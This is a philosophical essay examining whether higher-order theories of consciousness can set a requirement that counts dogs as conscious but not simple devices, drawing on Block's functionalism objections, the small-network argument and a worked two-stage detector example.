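# The liberalism–chauvinism dilemma for higher-order theories of consciousness

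## What do higher-order theories say?

Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state is conscious because its owner has a further mental state that represents being in it. The liberalism–chauvinism dilemma is an objection to these theories. If the further state can be very simple, some very simple machines seem to qualify as conscious, but if it must be complex, many animals seem not to qualify. Liberalism is ascribing mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinism is denying mental states to things that have them. Ned Block used both terms in 1978, in an argument with the same structure against functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is, regardless of what its owner is made of.

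The word "consciousness" covers several things. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block warned against mixing premises about one of them with premises about another, so we need two distinctions early on.

Higher-order theories distinguish conscious creatures from conscious mental states. A creature is conscious, in an everyday sense, when it is awake and responds to what it senses. Rosenthal (1986), in *Two Concepts of Consciousness*, argued that a creature can be conscious in this sense, and can perceive the things around it, while none of its mental states is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives the example of a mouse that stays in its hole because it sees a cat. The mouse is conscious of the cat, but higher-order theories address the further question of whether its seeing is a conscious state.

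The other distinction is between phenomenal consciousness and various functions that are also called consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as there is when someone tastes coffee or has a toothache. Thomas Nagel put the idea this way in his 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" A state may also be called "conscious" only in the sense that its subject can use it in reasoning and in deciding what to do. Few philosophers find such functions mysterious. Many doubt that an account of functions could ever explain what coffee tastes like to someone, but higher-order theorists think it can.

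### Unconscious perception and the transitivity principle

Higher-order theories start from the observation that perception can occur without consciousness. The standard laboratory example is visual masking, in which an experimenter flashes a word on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, then immediately replaces it with a jumble of shapes, the mask. Viewers report seeing only the jumble. Yet the hidden word can speed up their response to a related word that follows, an effect called subliminal priming, so their visual systems must have registered it.

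Brain injury produces more dramatic cases. People with blindsight have lost part of the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in the corresponding part of the visual field. When asked to guess whether an X or an O is there, they guess remarkably well, and they can reach for objects in the blind area with 80% or more of normal accuracy. D.F., a patient with damage to a different part of the visual system, could not tell which way a slot sloped but could post letters through it almost normally.

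Higher-order theorists say that an ordinary conscious perception differs from these because the person is aware of having it. Their answer rests on what they call the transitivity principle. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, think it is hard to deny the principle's negative form, which says that if someone is in no way aware of being in a state, that state is not conscious. If a man said he was in pain but wholly unaware of being in pain, few people would call his state a conscious pain.

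The principle can look circular, since "aware" sounds like another word for "conscious." Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that being aware *of* something consists in representing it, and that representation can be unconscious, as subliminal priming shows. An unconscious representation of a state can then explain why that state is conscious without presupposing consciousness.

Some kinds of awareness of a mental state are not enough to make it conscious. If a trusted friend tells me that I am jealous, I may come to know about my jealousy while it stays unconscious. The awareness has to seem direct to the person who has it, and it has to be awareness of oneself as being in the state. The full principle is therefore that a state is conscious when its owner is *appropriately* aware of being in it. Weisberg and Rosenthal leave "appropriately" to be defined within each theory, and the dilemma depends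 on how it is defined.

The transitivity principle is a plausible starting point, but it has serious opponents, and neither it nor the evidence forces anyone to accept a higher-order theory. Some philosophers explain masking and blindsight with a first-order theory, on which a perception is conscious when it is available to belief and reasoning, whether or not its owner is aware of having it. A few maintain that blindsight perceptions are phenomenally conscious but that the patients have no access to them. In 2016, Daniel Stoljar argued against the step from Nagel's phrase to the transitivity principle. On his reading, a state is phenomenally conscious when its nature is such that being in it makes the subject feel some way, and this implies nothing about awareness of the state. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that unconscious anxiety can change a person's mood without there being anything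 it is like to be in the anxiety. The objection works only if a changed mood is the kind of feeling Stoljar meant, and he could deny this.

### Four versions and one apple

Suppose a woman looks at a red apple. Her visual system goes into a state that represents something red and round. This is a first-order state, one that represents the world or the body. A higher-order state represents another of the subject's mental states. Higher-order theorists agree that her first-order state could occur unconsciously, just as the masked word was processed unconsciously. They disagree about what has to be added before there is something it is like for her to see the apple.

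On David Rosenthal's version, a person who consciously sees a red apple must actually have a thought, at roughly the same time, that she is seeing a red apple. Weisberg (2020), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, lists what this thought needs. It must assert that she is in the state, because wondering whether she sees an apple, or doubting it, need not make her aware of anything. It must seem to her that she did not infer it. It must also use concepts, refer to her as herself, and classify her state as one of seeing.

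Rosenthal holds that these thoughts are usually unconscious, which would explain why most people don't notice them when they look at fruit. A second-order thought becomes conscious only when a third-order thought represents it. This happens in introspection, when the woman turns her attention from the apple to her experience of seeing it. Because second-order thoughts need not be conscious, the theory avoids the regress that would follow if every conscious state needed a further conscious state to make it conscious.

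David Armstrong, from 1968, and William Lycan, in his earlier work, proposed an inner sense instead of higher-order thoughts. On this view, a person who sees red has a faculty that scans her visual states somewhat as her eyes scan a scene. It produces a perception of her experience of red that is as fine-grained as the experience itself. She needs no concept of seeing, or even of red, for this. Lycan argued that people are aware of far more in experience than they have concepts for, such as the many reds on one side of an apple. Rosenthal replies that comparative concepts such as "darker than" greatly extend the range of a person's concepts. He adds that an inner sense should have sensory qualities of its own, and that nobody finds any.

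Peter Carruthers raised a different difficulty. A scanner that reproduced visual experience in full detail would have to be nearly as complex as the visual system, and it is hard to say why a second system of that complexity would have evolved. Lycan has since abandoned the inner-sense theory. He now thinks that attention to a first-order state is enough to make it conscious, and he sees little reason to regard attention as a higher-order representation.

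Carruthers's earlier theory required no actual higher-order state. The woman's visual state is conscious if it is held in a short-term memory store where her mind-reading faculty, the capacity with which people attribute mental states to themselves and others, *could* immediately form the thought that she is seeing red. This is attractive because she seems to be conscious of the apple's sheen, bruise, stalk and shadow all at once, and forming a separate higher-order thought for each would take much more mental processing than having the disposition to form them.

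But it is unclear how a thought that someone never has could make her aware of anything, a complaint Rosenthal has pressed since his 1986 paper. The dispositional theory also seems to count too many states as conscious. Anyone can become aware of the feeling in their left foot when prompted, but it does not follow that the feeling was conscious all along. Carruthers answered the complaint about awareness by arguing that what a state represents depends partly on what the systems that use it can do with it, so a perception available to a mind-reading faculty represents both *red* and *seeming red*. This answer makes the theory depend on a contested account of how mental states get their content. Carruthers has since given up the theory, and by 2017 he was defending a first-order view.

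Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring, which he set out in a 2022 book, requires a more mechanical process. The brain's sensory areas can be active because an apple is present, because someone is imagining one, or because of random noise. On Lau's theory, an automatic mechanism has to tell these cases apart. When it classifies the woman's visual state as a real perception, it adds a marker that lets later systems use the information, without her having to think anything about herself.

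It is debatable whether this is a higher-order theory in the full sense. Weisberg and Rosenthal class it as a closely related view, because Lau does not endorse the transitivity principle and his mechanism does not represent the first-order state in a full-blown way. They also concede that it is unclear what evidence would decide whether the higher-order element in a brain is a mere pointer or a state with representational content. The classification matters little for the dilemma, because Lau still makes consciousness depend on something directed at first-order states. His theory therefore faces the same question as the others about how much that something must do.

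Uriah Kriegel proposes that the awareness of a conscious state is a part of that state that represents the rest of it. Richard Brown proposes that the higher-order state is itself the phenomenally conscious one. Neither proposal alone determines how rich the representation has to be.

In Rosenthal's theory, the higher-order state also determines what the experience is like. Suppose that the woman's visual system represents a green apple while her higher-order thought is that she is seeing a red one. According to Rosenthal, her conscious experience is of seeing red, and it would be the same if she were in no visual state at all. Critics such as Block count this as a refutation, since a theory meant to explain what makes a state conscious now allows consciousness without the state. Rosenthal (2026) defends the result in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* by citing change blindness, in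 which people fail to notice an obvious change in an object and go on seeming to see it as it was, although the visual system has registered the new version. If he is right, her experience of the apple can be no more detailed than her thought about it.

### What a setting is

Each version of higher-order theory specifies a kind of higher-order state, or a mechanism in place of one, but not how much of it consciousness requires. The required amount is the theory's setting.

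The thought that one is seeing a red apple might specify an exact shade or only that something reddish is in view, and its concepts might be demanding or thin. In his 1986 paper, Rosenthal keeps the concept of "I" very thin, requiring only a thought to the effect that whoever has that very thought is also in the state. The concept of seeing is harder to thin out. An animal that tracks where another's eyes point has a concept of seeing in some sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this concept concerns lines of sight and need not attribute any mental state. A concept that thin may no longer be higher-order. Theorists also have to specify the effects of the higher-order state. Lau's marker makes information usable by later systems, but a theorist still has to decide which systems, how many, and for what purposes.

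The woman with the apple counts as conscious under almost any version of these theories because, like any healthy adult, she has mind-reading, concepts, attention and a brain that usually tells perception from imagination. The theories disagree about a dog looking at the same apple. In his 1986 paper, Rosenthal takes it as plain that infants and most animals have conscious sensations, and argues that having a thought about a sensation takes little ability to think. If a creature can tell objects apart and learn regularities about them, it can have primitive thoughts about them, and in his view it needs no more than that to have thoughts about its most salient sensations. Carruthers noted that researchers dispute whether even chimpanzees can think about experiences as such, and concluded that few other mammals are likely to qualify. Both men were defending higher-order thought theories. They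 differ partly over whether the thought must be actual, but they disagree about the dog mainly because they differ over what it takes to have such a thought. A critic can fairly ask whether Rosenthal would have set the requirement so low if he had not already believed that infants and most animals have conscious sensations.

Lowering the requirement can make a theory too liberal. Robert Van Gulick suggested that the higher-order representation could be implicit in the way an experience connects with other states and with behaviour, so that animals without explicit concepts of experience could still qualify as conscious. But a creature's drinking implicitly represents its thirst, so by that standard every creature with mental states seems to qualify. *Armstrong's Just-so Story about Consciousness*, a chapter in a volume on Armstrong's work, closes with a similar worry about theories that explain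 consciousness as sensitivity to one's own states, since processes below the level of the person could surely achieve such sensitivity.

A small device could take the dog's place in the example. It has a light sensor joined to a second circuit that registers whether the sensor's reading is strong or faint, so it has a state about another of its own states. A higher-order theorist can object that the sensor's state is not a mental state, and that being aware of something non-mental, such as a liver or the apple, does not make it conscious. But the theorist then has to say what makes a state mental, and if very simple representation is enough, the sensor's state may well qualify. Excluding the device because it is made of wire and silicon would not fit the theory either, since Weisberg and Rosenthal explain higher-order representation by functional role and hold that any creature with states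 in the right roles is in conscious states. If the device is not to count as conscious, the setting has to exclude it without also excluding the dog.

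## What is Block's dilemma, and does it apply to higher-order theories?

Block raised an earlier version of the choice between the light sensor and the dog in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), where he argued that functionalists cannot describe pain in a way that covers every creature capable of feeling it and nothing else. Only part of his argument applies to higher-order theories, because functionalism is a theory of mental states of all kinds, whereas higher-order theorists want to know which mental states are conscious.

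### The argument of 1978

Functionalism replaced two earlier theories. Behaviourists identified pain with a disposition to behave in certain ways, such as wincing and crying out. Physicalists, in Block's sense of the word, identified it with a type of physical state, such as a particular kind of neural activity. Functionalists identify it by its causal role. In a simplified example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause anxiety, a desire to be rid of it, and wincing or moaning.

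Block explains the idea with a vending machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a dime gets a Coke and leaves the machine in the same state, while a nickel gets nothing but moves the machine into its second state. In the second state, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. These rules fully define the two states as functional states, and levers or relays could implement them equally well. Functionalists claim that a vastly longer set of such rules would capture wanting something or being in pain, though none of them thinks this machine wants a dime.

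Functionalists accused behaviourists of liberalism, because a thing could behave just like a person in pain without the inner states that cause the behaviour in people. They accused physicalists of chauvinism, because a theory on which pain is a human brain state rules out pain in creatures without brains. According to Block, the second accusation relies on the claim that no physical property seems to be common to everything that follows the vending machine's rules and to nothing else. Showing that the machine could be made of wood or metal is not enough, because objects of different materials can share a physical property such as temperature.

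Block then turned both accusations on the functionalists. He starts from a deliberately crude theory of pain: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and an utterance of "ouch," and worry causes a wrinkled brow. To define pain without using mental words, a functionalist replaces "pain" and "worry" with variables, a technique that David Lewis adapted from Frank Ramsey. The result is:

x is in pain if and only if there are two states, F₁ and F₂, such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes "ouch" and F₂, F₂ causes brow wrinkling, and x is in F₁.

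The original theory contained the word "pain" and so was true only of things that feel pain, but the definition is true of anything with two states connected in the right way. Block points out that we could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two such states, and that the machine would feel no pain.

A functionalist can reply that the real role of pain is much richer than this. Block's next example therefore copies a human being's entire functional organisation. He imagines a body that looks like yours from the outside but has a hollow head full of little men. Signals from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head, buttons there control the muscles, and a card on the wall shows which state the system is in. Each man has one simple job, such as pressing a certain button and changing the card to "M" whenever the card reads "G" and a certain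 light comes on. Together they follow the same rules as you do, so if this version of functionalism is true, the system has the same mental states as you.

In a second version, a billion people in China do the work by radio for an hour. One objection is that such a large system would run too slowly. Block doubts that speed matters, because he sees no contradiction in the idea of meeting intelligent beings with whom we could communicate only through time-lapse photography.

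Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt that there is anything it is like to be such a system. He doesn't rest his case on that intuition, since intuitions about minds are unreliable and it also seems unlikely that a brain would have experiences. He argues that we should reject a theory with an absurd consequence if nothing independently supports the consequence, nothing explains the absurdity away, and there is no good reason to believe the theory. He then argues that there are only poor reasons to define mental states by common-sense beliefs about their roles. For example, drinkers recognise the taste of tannin in wine at once, but common sense includes almost no beliefs about its causes and effects, so those beliefs could not distinguish it from another equally obscure taste.

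Functionalists can instead define mental states by their roles in scientific psychology, a position Block calls Psychofunctionalism. On this view, a system is in pain only if it has a state with the role that pain has in the best scientific theory of the mind. The machine with the tape-recorded "ouch" fails this test. The original head full of little men may fail it too, because it need not process information as humans do.

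But this version excludes too much. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write novels that we read. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. For instance, where human brains use more memory to save on computation, Martian brains might do the reverse. If mental states are the states described by human psychology, the Martians have none, and Block calls that conclusion crude human chauvinism.

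Functionalists might appeal to a universal psychology that covers both humans and Martians. But to build one, we would have to decide which creatures to study, so we would already need some idea of which ones have minds. Other sciences start with rough intuitive boundaries and refine them, and Block allows that psychology might do the same. He concedes that his problem would disappear if a universal psychology were possible, but he thinks we cannot now tell whether it is.

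In the last part of the paper, Block finds the same difficulty in how functionalists describe a system's inputs and outputs. If they describe these as nerve impulses, they exclude anything without nerves. If they describe them as movements of arms and legs, they exclude snake-like creatures that might have minds. If they number the inputs and outputs without describing them, they count far too many systems as having minds. Block imagines a rich sheik who manipulates Bolivia's economy until its financial magnitudes affect one another just as the sheik's own mental states do. The sheik may choose magnitudes as strange as the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block takes it as given that the economy would still have no mental states.

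Block also does not expect a physical description in between to succeed. A badly burned patient might communicate by thinking exciting and dull thoughts, which observers read from the brain's electrical activity as the dots and dashes of Morse code. The brain would then be part of the patient's output device. Functionalists hold that mental states have no common physical description, so they have little reason to expect one for outputs of this kind. Block presents this as a burden-of-proof argument, not a proof that no suitable description exists, and leaves functionalists to show how there could be one.

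### Replies and their costs

When Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that pain is a functional state, he tried to exclude minds made up of other minds. He stipulated that a creature that feels pain cannot be divided into parts that each have the organisation required for pain, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain.

Block finds it hard to word such a ban. If it excludes only things all of whose parts could feel pain, it allows the head full of little men, because its mechanical body feels nothing. If it excludes anything with a part that could feel pain, it also rules out pregnant women. A more careful ban would exclude only things with parts that could feel pain and that play a crucial role in the organisation of the whole.

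Block argues against Putnam's ban on sentient beings whose parts are themselves organised like sentient beings. He imagines people smaller than electrons who fly tiny spaceships in formations that behave exactly like ordinary atoms. A traveller who ate and breathed this matter for years would gradually come to consist of it. Her synapses would work as before, and Block thinks she would still feel pain, although the ban implies that she would not. People who lose one hemisphere also remain sentient, so each half of a normal brain may already have the organisation of a sentient being. The ban could then exclude nearly everyone. A defender could keep rewording it, but Block objects that this would be an ad hoc way to save the theory.

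Another reply adds a teleological requirement that a state must have a certain job, as the heart has the job of pumping blood. William Lycan, the inner-sense theorist discussed earlier, defends a functionalism of this kind. It gives a plausible reason to exclude the Bolivian economy, because its balance of payments has no job like that of a pain.

The teleological reply is less effective against the head full of little men, because each man has been trained for his job. A teleological functionalist can exclude this case by requiring that natural selection assign the jobs, but that would also exclude any machine that people design, however much like us it was, and a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that came into existence by chance. Some philosophers accept these results, but anyone who thinks the copy would feel pain will regard them as chauvinist.

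Michael Tye also argues from three cases that a system's past makes a difference to whether it is conscious. He thinks the head full of little men has no experiences, whereas a traveller made of the tiny people's matter does, and so does a person whose neurons surgeons replace one by one with silicon chips. Phillips (2020), reviewing *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, finds this unconvincing because Tye does not make clear how closely the little men copy human psychology. If they copy only the roles known to common sense, a difference in psychology would explain all three verdicts without appealing to the system's past.

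Other functionalists accept the consequence that Block finds absurd. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) reports their view that if your best friend turned out to have little men in his head, you should not conclude that he had no mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them say the contrary intuition comes from prejudice against minds that are slow, spread out or unfamiliar in shape.

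*Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) makes a similar complaint, arguing that every problem about experience in machines is equally a problem about experience in humans, so doubting only the machines is human chauvinism or a fallacy. Block's answer, from 1978, is that we know brains can have experiences because we have both brains and experiences. We have no comparable knowledge of the little men, and we can explain their system's winces without supposing it feels pain, since someone designed it to wince as we do. Phillips replies that we also know we are information-processing systems that have experiences. It isn't clear why our biology, rather than our information processing, should determine which other systems resemble us in the way that matters.

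Functionalists who do not want to attribute pain to Block's system of little men often ask for a more detailed account of the role of pain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the more detail they add, the fewer nonhuman creatures can satisfy the account. Lewis and Sydney Shoemaker suggested that a state might count as pain if it played the role approximately. This might include animals again, but only if someone specifies how close the approximation must be, which is nearly the same problem as deciding how much detail to require.

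### What carries over

Higher-order theories face Block's problem to the extent that their defenders explain higher-order representation by its causal role, as Weisberg and Rosenthal do. A theorist could instead identify higher-order states with a particular type of human brain activity. That would exclude the light sensor, but also brainless Martians, for the same reason physicalism did.

A higher-order requirement deals with only one of the two kinds of liberalism in Block's examples. The machine with the tape-recorded "ouch" is too simple to meet even a modest higher-order requirement, because neither of its states represents the other. A theorist can exclude the light sensor by requiring a richer representation of its first state.

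The same strategy handles a device that Block described in 1981, now called Blockhead. In Pelczar's version, from *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, a computer controls a human body by looking up each pattern of sensory signals in a spreadsheet, sending out the response listed beside it, and opening the next spreadsheet. The body behaves exactly as it would with a human brain. Pelczar defends a functionalism that concerns only a brain's inputs and outputs, so he is willing to ascribe a mind to such a system. Higher-order theorists need not do so, because finding a row in a table does not require a state that represents another of the system's states.

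The head full of little men is complex, though its parts are odd. Block describes a version in which the men carry out the basic operations of human psychology, so every psychological theory true of us is also true of the system. If human beings have higher-order thoughts because of their psychology, so does this system. It also has the concepts, the capacity for mind-reading and any mechanism for telling perception from imagination that a psychological theory attributes to us. Making a theory's psychological requirements stricter therefore can't exclude the system without also excluding humans.

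The case is especially awkward for Rosenthal. Block sees good reason to grant this system some mental states, such as memories, but he doubts that it has experiences. He considers the objection that it would believe it had a headache whenever the person it copied believed so, and answers that the belief could be false. Rosenthal cannot give that answer, because on his theory a suitable thought that one has a headache is enough for the experience of one. A critic who is certain that the little men produce no experience can therefore object to the whole theory, and changing the setting will not answer the objection. That critic's position is closer to Block's present view, on which consciousness depends on biology.

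Chauvinism also takes two forms. A theory excludes the Martians, who are as sophisticated as we are, when it depends too closely on the details of human psychology. A higher-order theory excludes the dog when it requires too much sophistication. Lowering that requirement may include the dog, but it need not include the Martians, whose higher-order states may be rich but of a different kind.

The choice between the light sensor and the dog carries over most directly to higher-order theories. The little men and the Martians raise separate questions, because neither case depends on how much higher-order representation a system has.

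### The calibration dilemma

The dilemma about settings can be stated exactly. For any system *s*, let r(s) be the amount of higher-order representation it has, measured on whatever scale a given theory uses. Lau's version would need a scale for the mechanism that tells perception from imagination. A setting is a point *d* on that scale, and under it *s* counts as conscious exactly when r(s) ≥ d. Let U be the set of systems that are clearly unconscious and C the set of systems that are clearly conscious. An escape from the dilemma is a setting that satisfies

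r(u) < d ≤ r(c), for every u in U and every c in C.

The dilemma is the claim that there is no such setting.

The dilemma is that every setting is too liberal or too chauvinistic. This is stronger than the claim that low settings are too liberal and high ones too chauvinistic, which leaves room for a correct setting in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "ouch" machine scores 0, the light sensor 2, the dog 5 and an adult human 9, and that a system counts as conscious if its score is at least the setting. A setting of 1 is too liberal because the light sensor passes, and a setting of 8 is too chauvinistic because the dog fails. But every setting above 2 and no higher than 5 classifies all four correctly.

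Given a finite list of clear cases, a theory can escape the dilemma exactly when every conscious system on the list scores higher than every unconscious one. A critic who says there is no escape must therefore produce a clearly unconscious system that scores at least as high as a clearly conscious one. The small-network argument, which holds that fewer than ten neurons can meet a theory's conditions, supplies at most the unconscious system. It may show that a tiny network passes a low threshold, but the critic still has to show that some clearly conscious animal would score no higher.

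In a weaker version of the dilemma, the problem is that too many settings work. Settings of 3 and 5 classify the four systems in the example the same way, but they classify a fish that scores 4 differently. If nothing in the theory or the evidence favours one setting over the other, neither is a principled threshold. This version is close to the other-systems argument, which holds that a theory cannot tell us which systems besides awake humans are conscious. Block's paper fits the weaker version better, since he put the burden of proof on his opponents and did not claim to have shown that their task was impossible.

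Both versions depend on assumptions that a higher-order theorist could reject:

- A single scale ranks every system. If one animal has richer concepts of its own mental states and another is better at telling perception from imagination, there may be no fact about which of them has more of what matters.

- Consciousness is all or nothing. A system that scores just below *d* counts as wholly unconscious, however close it comes. If consciousness comes in degrees, the scale could measure how conscious a system is, and no single point on it would have to separate the conscious systems from the rest.

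- Theorists have to fix *d*. Someone who is unsure where the line falls could instead assign probabilities to several settings, and conclude that the fish in the example is probably conscious, or probably not.

- We agree about enough cases to test a setting. The strong version needs uncontroversial members of both U and C, and a functionalist who is content to ascribe experiences to the little men may be equally relaxed about some simple machines. Phillips warns that our reactions are unreliable in both directions. A face or a lifelike movement can make us see a mind where there is none, and the sheer strangeness of a system may lead us to deny it one.

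- Each system is in fact either conscious or not, and the theorist's job is to find out which. Block himself thought that even a successful universal psychology would leave many possible organisms whose mental status was indeterminate. Phillips raises the possibility that consciousness is like wittiness, a real property but not a scientific kind, in which case neither psychology nor physiology might explain what makes something conscious.

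## What happens when the requirement is set very low or very high?

To show that every setting of the requirement fails, a critic has to find a clearly unconscious system with at least as much higher-order representation as some clearly conscious one. Critics have looked for the unconscious system among very small networks and for the conscious one among animals.

### Networks of fewer than ten neurons

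Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, asked how small a network could be and still satisfy various accounts of consciousness. Some neuroscientists link consciousness to recurrent processing, in which neurons send signals back to the neurons that drive them. Two neurons that excite each other do this. Others link consciousness to synchronised firing, which takes three neurons, or to a competition among neurons that ends with a stable winner, which takes about seven. A thermostat fits an account based on the loop between perception and action, and two neurons can model it, a sensory neuron and an output neuron that switches the heater.

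The argument has the same form each time. If a condition is sufficient for consciousness, then any network that meets it is conscious. A tiny network meets it but is not conscious, so the condition is not sufficient. Herzog and colleagues assume that such networks are not conscious because nobody would want to say they are. Some theorists say that such networks are very slightly conscious, and the argument does not work against these theorists.

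Herzog and colleagues mention higher-order theories in a single sentence, saying that similar considerations probably apply, and they describe no higher-order network. In *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) proposed four criteria for theories of consciousness and applied them to thirteen theories, including higher-order thought theory. It does well on the criterion that a theory should explain why people are sometimes conscious of a stimulus and sometimes not. According to the theory, the viewer in a masking experiment has a higher-order thought about seeing the mask but none about seeing the target.

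On the least demanding definition, a higher-order thought is just the second stage of a two-stage computation. Any two-stage computer program would then be conscious. The brain would also contain an enormous number of conscious subsystems, and the theorist would have to explain which of them contribute to the single consciousness we seem to have.

Masking rules out a literal version of this reading, on which any two-stage computation makes its content conscious. The brain can process the meaning of a masked word, which surely takes more than two stages, yet viewers don't see the word. A higher-order theorist therefore has to require at least that the second stage represents the first and does not merely work on its output. A very small device may meet that requirement too.

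### A two-stage device

Suppose a device must detect whether signal A or signal B is present. Its first unit receives a number, x, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 when A is present or −1 when B is present. The device answers "A" if x is positive and "B" if x is negative. Noise puts x on the wrong side of zero about 16% of the time, so the device is right about 84% of the time.

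A second stage then checks the first. Its output is "reliable" if x is above 1 or below −1, and "unreliable" otherwise. These are the possibilities when A is present (the figures for B are a mirror image):

| Value of x | Answer | Second stage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1 | A (right) | reliable | 0.5000 |
| 0 to 1 | A (right) | unreliable | 0.3413 |
| −1 to 0 | B (wrong) | unreliable | 0.1359 |
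| below −1 | B (wrong) | reliable | 0.0228 |

The output is "reliable" with probability 0.5228, and the answer is then right 0.5000/0.5228 of the time, or about 96%. When the output is "unreliable," the answer is right 0.3413/0.4772 of the time, or about 72%. So the second stage helps indicate how far to trust the first.

Five units are enough to build this. One carries x, one fires when x is above 0, one when x is above 1, and one when x is below −1. The fifth fires when either of the two units with cut-offs at 1 and −1 does. Whether the device has a higher-order state depends on which conditions a theorist imposes:

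| Condition on the higher-order state | Does the device meet it? |
|---|---|
| It occurs at about the same time as the first-order state and depends on it | Yes |
| It arises without inference | Yes, if this means only that no reasoning takes place. It is doubtful that anything *seems* direct to the device |
| It asserts something | Disputed. "Reliable" can be right or wrong, but a signal that can be wrong may not amount to an assertion |
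| It specifies which state its owner is in | Not as built, since "reliable" accompanies both answers. Reading the units for x above 1 and x below −1 separately would give "reliable A" and "reliable B" |
| It represents the first-order state and not just the outside signal | Disputed |
| The first-order state is a mental state | Disputed |
| It uses concepts and refers to its owner | No, on any ordinary view of concepts. Rosenthal's thin concept of "I" makes the second half easier to meet |
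| It tells externally caused activity from self-generated activity | No. The device never generates a value of x for itself |

In *Higher-order theories do just fine*, Michel and Lau reply that a few nodes in a hierarchy satisfy neither Rosenthal's theory nor Lau's. Their reply relies on conditions near the bottom of this table.

It is hard to settle whether "reliable" represents one of the device's own states. The number x is a state of the device, but it is also evidence about the signal. If A and B are equally common, the probability that the device's answer is right is

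1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|)),

which is above 88% exactly when x is beyond 1 in either direction. "Reliable" could therefore mean "my answer is more than 88% likely to be right," which concerns the device. It could also mean "one of the two signals is more than 88% likely to be present," which concerns the world. An engineer could even replace both stages with a single stage that gives four answers: definitely A, probably A, probably B and definitely B. With cut-offs at 1, 0 and −1, it would carry exactly the same information.

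Carruthers, in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, uses a similar idea to reinterpret experiments on animals. Monkeys and dolphins that cannot tell which of two responses is correct will sometimes choose a third, which lets them move on to the next trial. Some researchers concluded that the animals are aware of their own uncertainty. Carruthers replies that beliefs come in degrees. An animal with equally strong beliefs on both sides may feel anxious, look again, and then follow a rule of choosing the third option, without thinking about its beliefs.

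This gives higher-order theorists a way to exclude the device. They can say that "reliable" only shows how strongly the device registers A or B, and that a strong first-order state is not a state about a state. But someone who holds that a signal gets its meaning from how other systems use it could disagree. Suppose a further unit used "unreliable" only to make the device take another reading. The device would then seem to be correcting its own performance. Carruthers would reply, as he does about a dolphin that moves its head to get a better look, that this only requires a tendency to seek new information when beliefs are weak.

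### Adding neurons, complexity or something else

Another reply is that the device is too small. Herzog and colleagues respond by describing a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours. There is no obvious reason to think it more capable of consciousness than a chain of three. Doerig and colleagues add that millions of neurons all doing the same thing behave like one neuron. If we made a million copies of every unit in the device and sent the same x to all of them, its accuracy would still be 84%, 96% and 72%.

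Complexity looks like a better candidate. Herzog and colleagues agree that it matters, because networks of the same size can behave in trivial or very complicated ways depending on how their neurons connect, but they object that a few neurons can be complex. Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman had proposed a measure on which a group of neurons scores highly if its members interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest of the network, and if the group has many possible states. Herzog and colleagues designed a nine-neuron network that meets this standard, made up of three groups of three with weak connections between groups. Each neuron's state consists of *p* bits. The three neurons in a group agree on the first bit by majority vote within 100 milliseconds, on the second in the next 50, on the third in the next 25, and so on. The total time is always less than 200 milliseconds, however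 large *p* is, so each group can have any number of states.

This argument works better against a definition of complexity than against a claim about real brains. By the tenth bit, the neurons have only about 0.2 milliseconds to vote, less than the duration of a single nerve impulse. A neuron with thousands of precisely controlled states is also not a simple component, so counting neurons understates how much machinery the network contains. But a theorist who says that a certain score on a certain measure is enough for consciousness would have to explain why the speed limits of biological neurons matter. Herzog and colleagues ask what degree of complexity is enough, on what measure, and why, and a principled threshold would have to answer those questions.

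The third way out is to add an ingredient, but Doerig and colleagues warn that the added ingredient may explain consciousness better than the original mechanism did. Suppose a higher-order theorist adds that the second stage must send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. This excludes the device, which has no such system. But first-order theorists already say that a perception is conscious when it is available for belief and reasoning. They can accept the new ingredient and drop the second stage, since the ingredient alone excludes the device.

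The higher-order theorist can reasonably reply that there are two differences to explain. The first is that a person is conscious of the mask but not of the masked word. A general ability to reason can't explain this, because the person has that ability throughout. The second is that people have conscious states and the device has none, and here the ability to reason might matter. A higher-order state could explain the first difference even if something else is needed to explain the second. Ingredients that vary along with the higher-order state are a bigger problem for the theory. The mask may stop the word from reaching the reasoning system as well as preventing a higher-order thought about it, and then the first-order theorist has a competing explanation for both differences.

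### When "thought" means human thought

The theorist could instead set the requirement high and say that a higher-order thought is a thought in the ordinary sense, the kind that people have and no five-unit device has. Doerig and colleagues reply that a theory of consciousness should tell us which systems besides awake humans are conscious, and that a theory based on the normal human brain often cannot (the other-systems argument).

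One of their examples is a theory that links consciousness to signals between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. It is unclear what this theory implies about an animal without a thalamus. They also show a brain scan of a man who led a normal life despite having much less brain tissue than usual. If his brain contains an equivalent of the usual system, we need to know which of the system's properties the equivalent has to share. They compare this to explaining what Microsoft Word is by describing the software and hardware of a Windows computer. The description would be accurate, but it would not tell anyone whether a Mac could run Word.

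The same problem arises for higher-order theories if they leave "thought" undefined. We know that adult humans have thoughts, but we don't know which features of human thinking another system would need to have thoughts. Doerig and colleagues say that such a theory needs to explain what is essential to a thought and which other systems have an equivalent.

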